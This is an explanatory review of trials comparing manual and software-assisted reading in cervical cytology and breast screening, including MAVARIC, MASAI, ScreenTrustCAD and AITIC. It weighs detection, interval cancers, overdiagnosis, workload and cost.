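| Slides cleared unread | Share of all slides | CIN2+ missed, all samples | CIN2+ missed, routine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No further review" only | 22% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Also the lowest-risk fifth of the rest | 39% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Also the next fifth | 54% | 14.3% | 10.4% |
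| Also the middle fifth | 70% | 23.4% | 19.4% |

Clearing the lowest 22% of slides saves a lot of reading and misses little disease, but clearing 39% would miss about as large a share of CIN2+ as automated reading did.

Earlier studies of this category mostly used other readings of the slides as the reference. Bulgaresi and colleagues had staff rapidly review 24,503 slides that the older AutoPap system had put in the category, and 98.6% were negative. Vassilakos and colleagues found that the category included none of the high-grade smears but 5.8% of the low-grade ones. The low-grade smears matter because some women with them have CIN2+, as the Manchester results show.

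### Whether the reader is the weaker step

The 3.1% of disease that the software missed when clearing slides and the 8% lost in automated reading measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that the person is the weak part of the system. The 8% is a net loss. Automated reading missed 83 of the 660 cases that manual reading found (12.6%), but it also found 31 cases that manual reading missed. The 3.1% has no such offset, and its denominator is all the CIN2+ in women with a FocalPoint ranking.

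The software also has an easier task than the reader. To clear slides, it only has to identify the fifth that look safest, and it can leave anything doubtful. The reader has to decide about all the rest, including the hardest. Subtle disease is also more likely to be missing from the count on cleared slides, because most disease there would be counted only if the manual reader found it, whereas on other slides either reading could reveal it.

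The review of missed slides allows a fairer comparison. Manual reading, automated reading or both flagged 691 women with CIN2+. If the unreviewed slides divide as the reviewed ones did, the software failed to present the abnormality in about 20 of these women, and readers failed to recognise it in about 63 of the other 671. By this estimate, the software presented 97% of the abnormalities and readers recognised 91% of those. Even if the software had selected slides and fields perfectly, automated reading would still have missed about 63 cases, about twice as many as the 31 that manual reading missed.

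Automated reading therefore lost the most cases at the recognition step. But readers in the same laboratory flagged 660 of the 691 cases (96%) when they searched whole slides themselves, so limited ability alone can't explain the loss. It arose when they used the software, which showed them isolated fields with less context. They also worked faster and perhaps expected anything important to be obvious. These estimates exclude disease that neither reading flagged, and they may change if a laboratory presents the fields differently.

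### Speed, cost and monotony

In stopwatch timings after nearly three years, readers spent 1.3 to 1.6 minutes on the first reading of a slide with automation and 5.3 to 5.4 minutes without it. A survey of ordinary working days gave longer times, about 3 minutes with automation and 6.4 to 7 minutes without, probably because it included pauses and paperwork. Rapid review and other duties took up much of the time saved. Over a full day, readers completed 66 to 75 slides with automation and 40 to 42 without, an increase of 60–80%. By these figures, a laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time readers instead of eight or nine.

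Equipment costs offset much of this saving. Automation raised the cost of preparing a slide from £2.97 to £3.85, at 2007 prices, and reduced staff costs based on the working-day survey from £2.63–2.81 to £1.46–1.75. The total cost per slide fell from £5.60–5.78 to £5.31–5.60. These estimates use the manufacturers' indicative prices and assume that each machine runs at full capacity, which would have required many English laboratories to merge.

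The cost per case of CIN2+, including HPV tests, colposcopy and treatment, was almost the same with automated reading (£2,892) as with manual reading (£2,838). Manual reading costs about £1,900 more per 1,000 women and finds 0.9 more cases, so each extra case costs roughly £2,100. This figure is uncertain because the numbers of cases are small. Kitchener and colleagues estimated an 80% probability that manual reading is better value if the NHS is willing to pay £5,000 for each extra case.

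Kitchener and colleagues also modelled outcomes for 10,000 women over their lifetimes. With manual reading, 69 would develop cervical cancer and 12 would die of it, compared with 72 and 13 with automated reading. Manual reading would cost £27,863 for each year of life it saved. The body that advises the NHS on value for money had no firm rule for costs between £20,000 and £30,000. When the model also allowed for quality of life, automated reading was better on both cost and benefit, because fewer healthy women had the distress of a false alarm. Kitchener and colleagues advise great caution about this result, since the trial did not measure how long such distress lasts or how much it matters to women.

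All five readers who used the automated systems strongly agreed that the work was more monotonous than manual reading. Four preferred manual reading overall and found it easier to concentrate on, while the fifth had no overall preference. All five also reported physical discomfort, including motion sickness and eye strain, with the ThinPrep microscope, which the manufacturer later modified.

Monotony may have contributed to the interpretation errors, but the trial did not test this. Inexperience is a less likely cause, because disagreements between the two readings were spread evenly over the three years. However, the readers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. One reader suggested reviewing slides on which the manual and automated results differed, but the protocol ruled this out to keep the readings independent.

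### Why other trials found parity or gains

Many other studies found that automated reading detects at least as much disease as manual reading. The summaries by Kitchener and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared and counted different things.

Some studies changed both the slide preparation and the reading method. In Australia, Davey and colleagues (2007) made two slides from each of 55,164 samples, a conventional smear read manually and a ThinPrep slide read with the imager. The imager detected 1.29 more cases of high-grade disease, confirmed on tissue, per 1,000 women, and fewer ThinPrep slides were inadequate (1.8% compared with 3.1%). A laboratory replacing conventional smears with the whole ThinPrep system could expect such a gain, but the comparison does not show whether the gain came from the software or the cleaner slides.

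Roberts and colleagues separated the effect of the imager from that of the slide type in a smaller trial of 11,416 samples. They read each conventional slide manually, and each ThinPrep slide both manually and with the imager. There were 28 false negatives with conventional slides, 14 with the imager and 9 with manual reading of ThinPrep slides. The imager therefore did better than manual reading of conventional slides but worse than manual reading of ThinPrep slides, which it was designed for. The five-case difference between the two ThinPrep readings could easily be due to chance, but the pattern would reconcile the Australian gain with the Manchester loss.

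In an American study sponsored by Cytyc, Biscotti and colleagues had the same staff read 9,550 ThinPrep slides manually and, 48 days later, with the imager. Both readings used the same slides, so the preparation can't explain the results. Sensitivity for high-grade smears was 74.1% manually and 79.9% with the imager, and for low-grade or worse it was almost the same (79.7% and 79.2%). Wilbur and colleagues reported a larger gain for the FocalPoint Guided Screener on 12,313 slides. Sensitivity for high-grade smears rose from 65.7% to 85.3%, while specificity fell by 2.6%.

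Both studies used a panel's reading of the slide as the reference, rather than a tissue diagnosis. They would not count a woman with a borderline smear and CIN2+ as a missed high-grade case, whereas the Manchester trial, MAVARIC, counted her as a missed case of CIN2+ if her HPV test was positive. Two-thirds of the cases that only manual reading found in MAVARIC had such low-grade smears. The other third had high-grade smears, so the choice of endpoint does not explain them.

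The standard of manual reading may have mattered too. English laboratories gave every negative slide a rapid second look, while American rules required a recheck of only 10%. Software has more room to improve on manual readers who find 65.7% of high-grade smears, as in the study by Wilbur and colleagues, than on readers in a laboratory with thorough checks.

Several American laboratories compared their results before and after they adopted the ThinPrep imager. Miller and colleagues found 42% more high-grade smears afterwards, and Lozano found 38% more. Biopsies confirmed CIN2+ after 83% of Lozano's high-grade smears with the imager and 84% without it, so false alarms alone don't explain the increase. Changes in the women screened or in the laboratory's staff and habits could also have contributed to such increases.

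The Scottish trial, which is closer to MAVARIC, randomly allocated about 110,000 samples in six laboratories to manual reading or the ThinPrep imager. Readers reported high-grade changes in 1.38% of manual slides and 1.45% of automated ones (p = 0.51), and the investigators concluded that automated reading was safe and more efficient. But each slide was read by only one method and the outcome was the smear grade, so the trial was less able to detect a small loss in detection. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way for the difference between the two rates. In Manchester, the high-grade rates differed by less than 0.1 point (1.28% for manual reading and 1.21% for automated), too little for a trial like the Scottish one to detect reliably.

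Not all the results fit the explanation that faster reading caused the Manchester loss. Biscotti and colleagues reported that readers typically doubled their daily output with the imager without losing sensitivity. Roberts and colleagues found a productivity gain of only 27% over manual reading of liquid-based slides, and their imager results were, if anything, worse than the manual ones. The studies timed readers differently, and only a trial that assigned readers to work at different speeds could show how much speed matters.

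MAVARIC took place in one laboratory, and a handful of people did the automated readings. Its confidence interval reflects the number of slides but not the possibility that other readers would have used the systems better or worse. In the Scottish trial, the share of manually read slides with low-grade changes ranged from 4.5% to 9.2% between laboratories, so readers differ in their threshold for reporting these changes. Even so, MAVARIC is stronger evidence than the other studies on whether automated reading of liquid-based slides finds as much CIN2+ as manual reading, because it compared both readings of the same slides and used tissue diagnoses.

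### The recommendation against automated reading

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing automated reading in English cervical screening, mainly because they did not think the extra speed could justify the loss of sensitivity. They also found that the value for money was marginal at best and that readers preferred manual work. They would reconsider if conclusive evidence showed that the sensitivity problem had been solved and that cost-effectiveness was much better.

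They were more favourable to "no further review". A laboratory could use FocalPoint only to clear the safest slides and have its staff read the others manually, without buying the guided microscopes. They estimated that this would cut the cost per slide from £5.29 to £5.01, or to £5.18 if staff rapidly reviewed the cleared slides. Reading all the slides manually would still be worth the money if the NHS were willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ detected. That calculation included non-routine samples, which accounted for most of the cases the software missed, so restricting it to routine samples should make clearing slides compare better with reading them all manually.

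MAVARIC tested rule-based software, and its results may not hold for deep-learning systems that present a gallery of cells. Bao and Wang's randomised comparison of AI-assisted and expert reading used tissue diagnoses, but in women whom doctors had already referred for examination. MAVARIC's design could extend such a comparison to ordinary screening. If each slide were read both manually and with a gallery, and every woman flagged by either reading had a colposcopy, investigators could compare the sensitivity of the two methods without taking biopsies from thousands of healthy women.

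## Trials of AI-supported reading in mammography screening

### One reader with older CAD

CADET II, whose main results appeared in 2008, tested whether one reader with older CAD could replace two readers. It randomly assigned women in the NHS breast screening programme to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* The two small groups had 12 and 8 cancers, so the result depends on the 28,723 women whose mammograms were read both ways. As in MAVARIC, the investigators compared the two methods on the same images.

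AuntMinnie (2008) reports that the 27 readers included radiologists, breast clinicians and radiographers, and used a later version of ImageChecker. One reader with CAD detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers detected 7.06. Recall was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with double reading. For every 1,000 women, a service that switched to one reader with CAD would save 1,000 readings but would pay for the software and recall about five more women. Fiona Gilbert, who led the trial, recommended arbitration for CAD readings to keep recalls down.

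CADET II could not show which method leaves fewer interval cancers. Women in the large group had both readings, so both had usually missed any cancer that surfaced later. To compare interval cancers, a trial needs separate groups of women, each with one kind of reading, and the groups must be very large because interval cancers are rare.

### How MASAI divided the reading

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the image archive randomly allocated the other 105,934 after the radiographer had taken the mammogram. Most were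 aged 40–74 and had screening every 18 months to two years.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the mammogram before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

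In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they deliberately showed radiologists the AI score to make use of the bias it would introduce. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. This uses the prevalence effect to benefit the programme, but it may also make radiologists miss more cancers when scores are low.

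The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They could not be blinded to the group because the scores were on the screen. Two investigators were also readers, but only the principal investigator, Kristina Lång, knew the interim results before enrolment ended.

### Cancers, recalls and readings

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
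|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, of whom 76 had cancer. The investigators had feared that single reading would make radiologists anxious and increase referrals to consensus meetings, but about 3.8% of examinations led to these referrals, nearly the same as in the standard group.

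The trial did not measure reading time, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the number of readings for the first 80,000 women that one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have needed 4.6 months less for the AI group than for the standard group. The actual saving would be smaller if radiologists take longer when they know nobody else will check the mammogram, and larger if a low AI score makes them read faster.

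An interim analysis of those 80,000 women had shown a smaller difference, with 244 cancers detected in the AI group and 203 in the standard group. It was done to decide whether the trial could safely continue, which required a minimum detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women. This minimum was lenient, since the programme usually found about 5 per 1,000, and AI-supported reading found 6.1.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that the advantage grew because radiologists got used to the software and trusted it more. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 women, or 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000. But detection in the standard group fell over the same period, and the difference between the early and late ratios could easily be due to chance.

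The interim report also shows how cancers were distributed across the scores in the AI group.

| Score | Readers | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year. One who read only examinations with scores of 1–7 would find about one cancer a year. The table includes only cancers that a radiologist recalled, so any cancer missed in this group would not appear in it.

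Lång and colleagues inferred from the unchanged false-positive rate that access to the software's output had not caused harmful automation bias. But that rate reflects only one form of the bias, in which radiologists follow false marks. Cancers missed because radiologists relied on a low score would show up as interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear.

### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

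The trial's primary outcome was the interval cancer rate. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the investigators fix in advance. They tolerate some possible loss because the new method has another advantage, in this case fewer readings. Lång and colleagues set the margin at a 20% increase in interval cancers, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data could rule out a larger increase. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase is about 0.35 more cases per 1,000 women, or 19 more in a group of this size.

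The confidence interval contains the true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. Where it lies determines the conclusion:

- If the whole interval is below 1.2, the new method is non-inferior.
- If the whole interval is below 1, the new method also reduces interval cancers.
- If the interval extends above 1.2, the trial has not shown non-inferiority, even if the observed ratio is favourable.

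MASAI's confidence interval is entirely below 1.2, so AI-supported reading passed the test for non-inferiority. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, including no change. If the two methods really led to equal numbers of interval cancers, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

The result is often reported as a reduction. ecancer, for example, writes that AI-supported reading reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the following years. The 12% is the difference between 82 and 93 cases, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls non-significant. The Asco Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If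 AI-supported reading did prevent 12% of interval cancers at these rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The conclusion also depends on the non-inferiority margin, which the investigators set at 20%. By the usual formula for such a confidence interval, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. The observed difference favours AI, so a large increase in interval cancers is unlikely. But a screening programme that would not risk an 18% increase in exchange for fewer readings does not have to accept the investigators' margin or the conclusion based on it.

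The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer prognosis (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures descriptively. Even for the poorer-prognosis subtypes, where the relative difference was largest, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, which is compatible with no difference.

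### What higher sensitivity means here

Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group (80.5% sensitivity) and 262 of 355 in the standard group (73.8%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Known cancers included both screen-detected and interval cancers.

Random allocation should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, but doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, which is more than chance would usually produce. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screen or later, and earlier diagnosis may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed.

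Both kinds raise sensitivity because they count in both the numerator and the denominator. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers, so the higher sensitivity is not separate proof that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

In the interim analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (those that have not yet invaded surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without. Commentators asked whether the difference reflected overdiagnosis (medwireNews, 2023). Lång and colleagues acknowledged that the software might be oversensitive to calcifications, the typical sign of in situ cancer. They also thought some of the increase could be temporary, since a more sensitive method finds a backlog of disease when a programme first uses it.

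In the full results, screening found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without. Hernström and colleagues respond to the concern by pointing to the grades of the DCIS cases, which made up most of the in situ cancers.

| Cancers detected at screening | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| DCIS, low grade | 3 | 3 |
| DCIS, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 |
| DCIS, high grade | 32 | 20 |
| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 |
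| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 |

Low-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to remain harmless, did not increase. High-grade DCIS, which often becomes invasive, accounted for 12 of the 21 extra cases. The investigators accept that the nine extra intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis.

Their reply doesn't address the invasive cancers. Of the 53 extra ones, 33 were grade I, whose cells look most like normal tissue and which tend to grow slowly. Small size and lack of spread to the lymph nodes can't distinguish real benefit from overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually be small and confined to the breast too. The European position paper nevertheless treats the increase in such cancers as a sign of benefit. The 21 extra cancers of subtypes with a poorer prognosis give Hernström and colleagues a better argument. These subtypes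 include triple-negative cancer, with 16 cases found in the AI group compared with 6 in the control group.

Radiologists found 44 cancers larger than 20 millimetres at screening in the AI group and 48 in the group without AI. The next screening round should show fewer cancers, and fewer large ones, in the AI group if AI-supported reading brings diagnosis forward, but little change if the extra cancers are mostly overdiagnosed. MASAI covered only one round, a limitation also noted in AJMC.

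### Readers, software, deaths and costs

MASAI tested one version of one program on images from one manufacturer's machines, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö did all the reading. Lång and colleagues reply that performance will vary between programs, but probably less than it varies between radiologists. They plan to keep the trial's mammograms to test later versions against the known outcomes. Such tests would show how a new version scores the images, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

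Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone in the AI group. The investigators acknowledge that results may be worse with less experienced readers, and that other programmes may need different rules about who can read alone. Radiologists also had to dismiss many of the software's findings. Sweden's recall rate is low by international standards, and false alarms may rise in a service whose radiologists recall women more readily.

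No developer funded the trial. The money came from the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government.

The trial has no data on deaths from breast cancer. Its investigators use interval cancers as an earlier measure because these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, and they argue that finding cancers at an earlier stage should make treatment easier. Lång and colleagues caution that although tomosynthesis also detects more cancers than standard mammography, studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

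The protocol included a cost-effectiveness analysis. Hernström and colleagues described it as under way in February 2025, but in their 2026 conclusions the investigators still left cost-effectiveness to future research. It will depend on the price of the software and on what happens after screening. Avoiding 48,000 readings saves money, while diagnosing and treating 76 more women initially adds costs. Earlier treatment may later recover some of those costs, except when the cancer was overdiagnosed.

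### Flags raised only by the software

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used Lunit's Insight software as an independent reader of 55,581 mammograms. Two radiologists also read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. AuntMinnie describes it as a paired-reader non-inferiority study. If either radiologist or the software flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists with access to the software's information decided whether to recall the woman.

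Because every mammogram had all three readings, the investigators could compare how many cancers different combinations would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the software detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The software alone was also non-inferior to two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). Even with the software alone, two radiologists at the meeting examined every mammogram it flagged, but nobody would have read the rest.

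*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the software also led to 4% fewer recalls than double reading. Both combinations include the same first radiologist, so they differ only in the women whom the software or the second radiologist added. The consensus meeting must therefore have recalled fewer of the women added by the software than of those added by the second radiologist, and found more cancer among the women the software added.

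The totals do not show whether the software raised fewer additional flags or radiologists dismissed more of them at the meeting. Radiologists at these meetings also knew the software's assessment of every case. They may have given less weight to a radiologist's suspicion when the software's assessment differed, which could have affected the results for double reading too.

MASAI provides more direct evidence that radiologists often dismiss strong warnings. In the interim data, the software rated 490 examinations in the top 1% for risk. Radiologists recalled only 189 of these women (38.6%), even though they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer, accounting for more than half of all cancers detected in the AI group. Some of the 301 women who were not recalled may also have had cancer, as did 93 women whom arbitrators declined to recall in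 the British simulation.

If radiologists had recalled all 490, they would have recalled about 35% more women in the AI group. Their freedom to reject the software's flags kept the false-positive rate level in MASAI, and probably in ScreenTrustCAD. The harm from rejecting flags depends on how many of them were correct, which only follow-up of the women can show.

ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI also handled automation bias differently. Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the software's result until the meeting, so it could not influence their first readings, while those in MASAI knew the score throughout. Detection rose more in MASAI, but the trials used different software and different rules for sending women to a second reader, so the timing of the software's result may not be the reason.

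### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

In the AI strategy tested in the Spanish study AITIC, the software cleared low-risk mammograms without human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations under this strategy. The study was prospective but not randomised. Its investigators compared the AI strategy with standard reading of the same examinations, so the standard reading could reveal some of the cancers that the software would have cleared.

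*Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* (Institut national du cancer, 2026) reports that the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, a relative increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and did not meet the non-inferiority criterion. About seven more women were recalled for each extra cancer detected.

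Since clearing mammograms can't add recalls or detections, both increases must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read with the software's help. With standard mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points, but both remained stable with tomosynthesis. The reduction in workload was similar for the two types of image.

Interim data from MASAI, in Sweden, suggest that leaving low-risk mammograms (scores of 1–7) unread would have avoided 30,464 of the AI group's 46,345 readings and 253 of its 617 recalls of women without cancer, but would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers detected. Women who reported a symptom such as a lump complicate this calculation, because the radiologist could recall them for that reason even if the mammogram looked normal. A service that left low-risk mammograms unread would need another way to act on symptoms.

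### Other prospective results

South Korea's screening programme uses single reading, so the AI-STREAM study there compared radiologists' single readings with and without AI software. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%, and the recall rate did not change significantly. Using the software this way does not reduce the number of readings.

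Hernström and colleagues describe two smaller European studies. In the Hungarian study of 15,953 women, adding AI to one reader increased detection by about as much as in ScreenTrustCAD. The Spanish study compared AI-supported double reading with earlier double reading of similar women. On standard mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recall from 6.2% to 6.6%, but changes in staff or practice between the two periods could have contributed.

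In the British GEMINI study of 10,889 women, the program Mia raised cancer detection by 10.4% and cut workload by up to 31%, according to Intelligibberish's *UK's Largest AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Shows 10% More Cancers Detected* (2026). At CADET II's overall detection rate, a 10.4% increase among this many women would mean about nine more cancers detected. Employees of Mia's developer took part in the study.

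### Trials in the United States and the United Kingdom

The American trial PRISM randomly assigns mammograms to be read by one radiologist alone or by one radiologist using Transpara, the program used in MASAI. The trial has $16 million in funding from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute and will include hundreds of thousands of mammograms, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*. Radiologists make every final decision. Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, cites the rapid adoption of older CAD as a reason to test AI in practice before relying on it. PRISM had not reported results by October 2026.

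The UK trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025). The government is providing £11 million through the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Women already due for routine screening are invited to take part. The aim is for one specialist using AI to do the work that now requires two. The department's announcement describes this as safe and efficient, although the trial had not yet tested it. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* adds that the trial will use five AI platforms and was due to start in April 2025. Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick leads the trial.

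EDITH could settle whether AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, which MASAI left open. British women are screened every three years, so more cancers surface between screens than with more frequent screening. The British archive that Kelly and colleagues studied had about 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a trial of 700,000 women divided equally between AI-supported and standard reading would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. The chance would be much lower for any one of the five products, and the investigators would have to wait three years after the last woman's screen to count the cases.

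### How much people read in each trial

| Study | People read, with software | People read, in comparison | Cancers per 1,000, with software and in comparison | Recall, with software and in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II | Every mammogram once | Every mammogram twice | 7.02 and 7.06 | 3.9% and 3.4% |
| MASAI | 93% once, 7% twice | Every mammogram twice | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
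| ScreenTrustCAD (one radiologist plus software) | Every mammogram once, and software flags at a meeting | Every mammogram twice | 4% more | 4% fewer |
| AITIC | About a third of mammograms | Every mammogram | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| AI-STREAM | Every mammogram once | Every mammogram once | 5.70 and 5.01 | No significant change |
| PRISM | Every mammogram once | Every mammogram once | No results yet | No results yet |
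| EDITH | Every mammogram once | Every mammogram twice | No results yet | No results yet |

In these studies, less human reading was not associated with lower detection. CADET II and ScreenTrustCAD both replaced a second reader, and detection changed little. MASAI reduced human reading slightly less than those two trials did and AITIC reduced it more, and both found more cancers. Better software may partly explain the difference from CADET II. The rules for combining software and readers also differed, and the trials can't separate these effects. MASAI, for example, simultaneously changed the number of readers and gave them scores and marks.

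AI-STREAM and PRISM compare AI-assisted readers with a single unaided reader, which leaves more room for improvement than a comparison with two readers would. A good result from PRISM would support giving American radiologists the software, but it would not show that a European programme can drop its second reader.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled detection ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55) for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions. A programme deciding how to divide reading between AI and human readers should instead look at the trial whose division is closest to its own. MASAI is so far the only trial that compares interval cancers between separate randomised groups.

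## Accuracy, workload and cost in working cytology laboratories

Cervical laboratories that adopt automated reading often compare results from the year before with results from the year after. These studies can cover more slides than a trial, and ordinary staff read the slides. But many of the studies count abnormal reports, and a laboratory can report more abnormalities without finding more disease.

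### Before and after the ThinPrep Imaging System

Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh introduced the ThinPrep Imaging System in December 2004. Chivukula, Saad and colleagues (2007), in *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)*, compare 95,899 smears that staff read manually the year before with 104,457 that the same staff read with the imager. High-grade reports rose from 0.60% to 0.68% of smears (p = 0.022), and the investigators conclude that the imager detects high-grade lesions more accurately.

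Their biopsy results support this less clearly. The table includes women with reports of either high-grade or ASC-H (atypical cells that might be high-grade).

| Per 1,000 smears | Manual reading | With the imager |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade reports | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| ASC-H reports | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| CIN1 on biopsy after either report | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| CIN2+ on biopsy after either report | 2.9 | 3.1 |

With the imager, the laboratory issued 18% more of these reports per smear, but doctors found only 6% more CIN2+, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CIN1, which doctors do not usually treat, rose by a third. In each period, about 30% of the women had no biopsy, so a change in follow-up doesn't explain why CIN2+ rose less than the reports did.

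Other changes could have affected the results. The laboratory had started using the imager's stain six months before the imager itself, and doctors may have begun ordering HPV tests after ASC-H reports. In Lozano's laboratory, by contrast, biopsy findings kept pace with the increase in reports.

In Pittsburgh, 17 cytotechnologists each manually reread 200 slides that they had called negative with the imager. They found four missed abnormalities, all low-grade, in the 3,400 slides, or 0.12% (the published figure of 0.012% is an error). This check was too small to rule out missed high-grade disease. If the laboratory missed 8% of high-grade smears when using the imager, a sample of this size would typically contain only two or three missed high-grade smears, and might by chance contain none.

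### A Chinese programme with 0.7 million women

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme in Hubei province that used deep-learning software to screen about 700,000 women in 2017 and 2018. Bao and Wang's randomised comparison was a separate study.

The software gave each slide a score and displayed the 20 most suspicious images. Technicians graded the slides it classified as abnormal and rapidly reviewed the rest, so the "AI" results also include human judgement. Five cytologists who did not know these results then read all 34,738 slides from the abnormal group under the microscope, mixed with a random sample of 63,811 from the normal group, about a tenth of the total.

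The cytologists gave the same grade as the AI-assisted reading on 94.7% of the slides. The kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.92. The cytologists also confirmed 99.1% of the sampled normal slides. When the two readings differed, the investigators needed biopsies to determine which was right.

Doctors took biopsies from 6,697 women and found 1,088 cases of CIN2+, including 82 cancers. The cytologists had called 23 of these women's slides normal, and the AI-assisted reading had called one normal. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the cytologists read every slide in the abnormal group but only a tenth in the normal group. If that tenth was representative, the AI-assisted reading missed about ten cases in the whole programme, though with a single case to estimate from, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to more than 50.

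Biopsy numbers were also very unequal. Among women whose slides the cytologists had called normal and the AI-assisted reading abnormal, 254 had a biopsy, compared with only 24 after the opposite disagreement. The programme sent women to colposcopy immediately only for low-grade or worse changes or ASC-H, and most of the abnormalities that only the cytologists reported were milder. This verification bias hides more of the disease missed by the AI-assisted reading than of the disease missed by the cytologists.

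Bao and colleagues also found that sensitivity for CIN2+ was 90.1% for AI-assisted reading and 84.3% for the cytologists, with specificities of 94.8% and 95.2%. They counted ASC-H and low-grade or worse reports as positive, and treated every woman with two normal readings as healthy. The programme found 155 cases of CIN2+ per 100,000 women, compared with 125 in China's national programme, but the two programmes screened different women.

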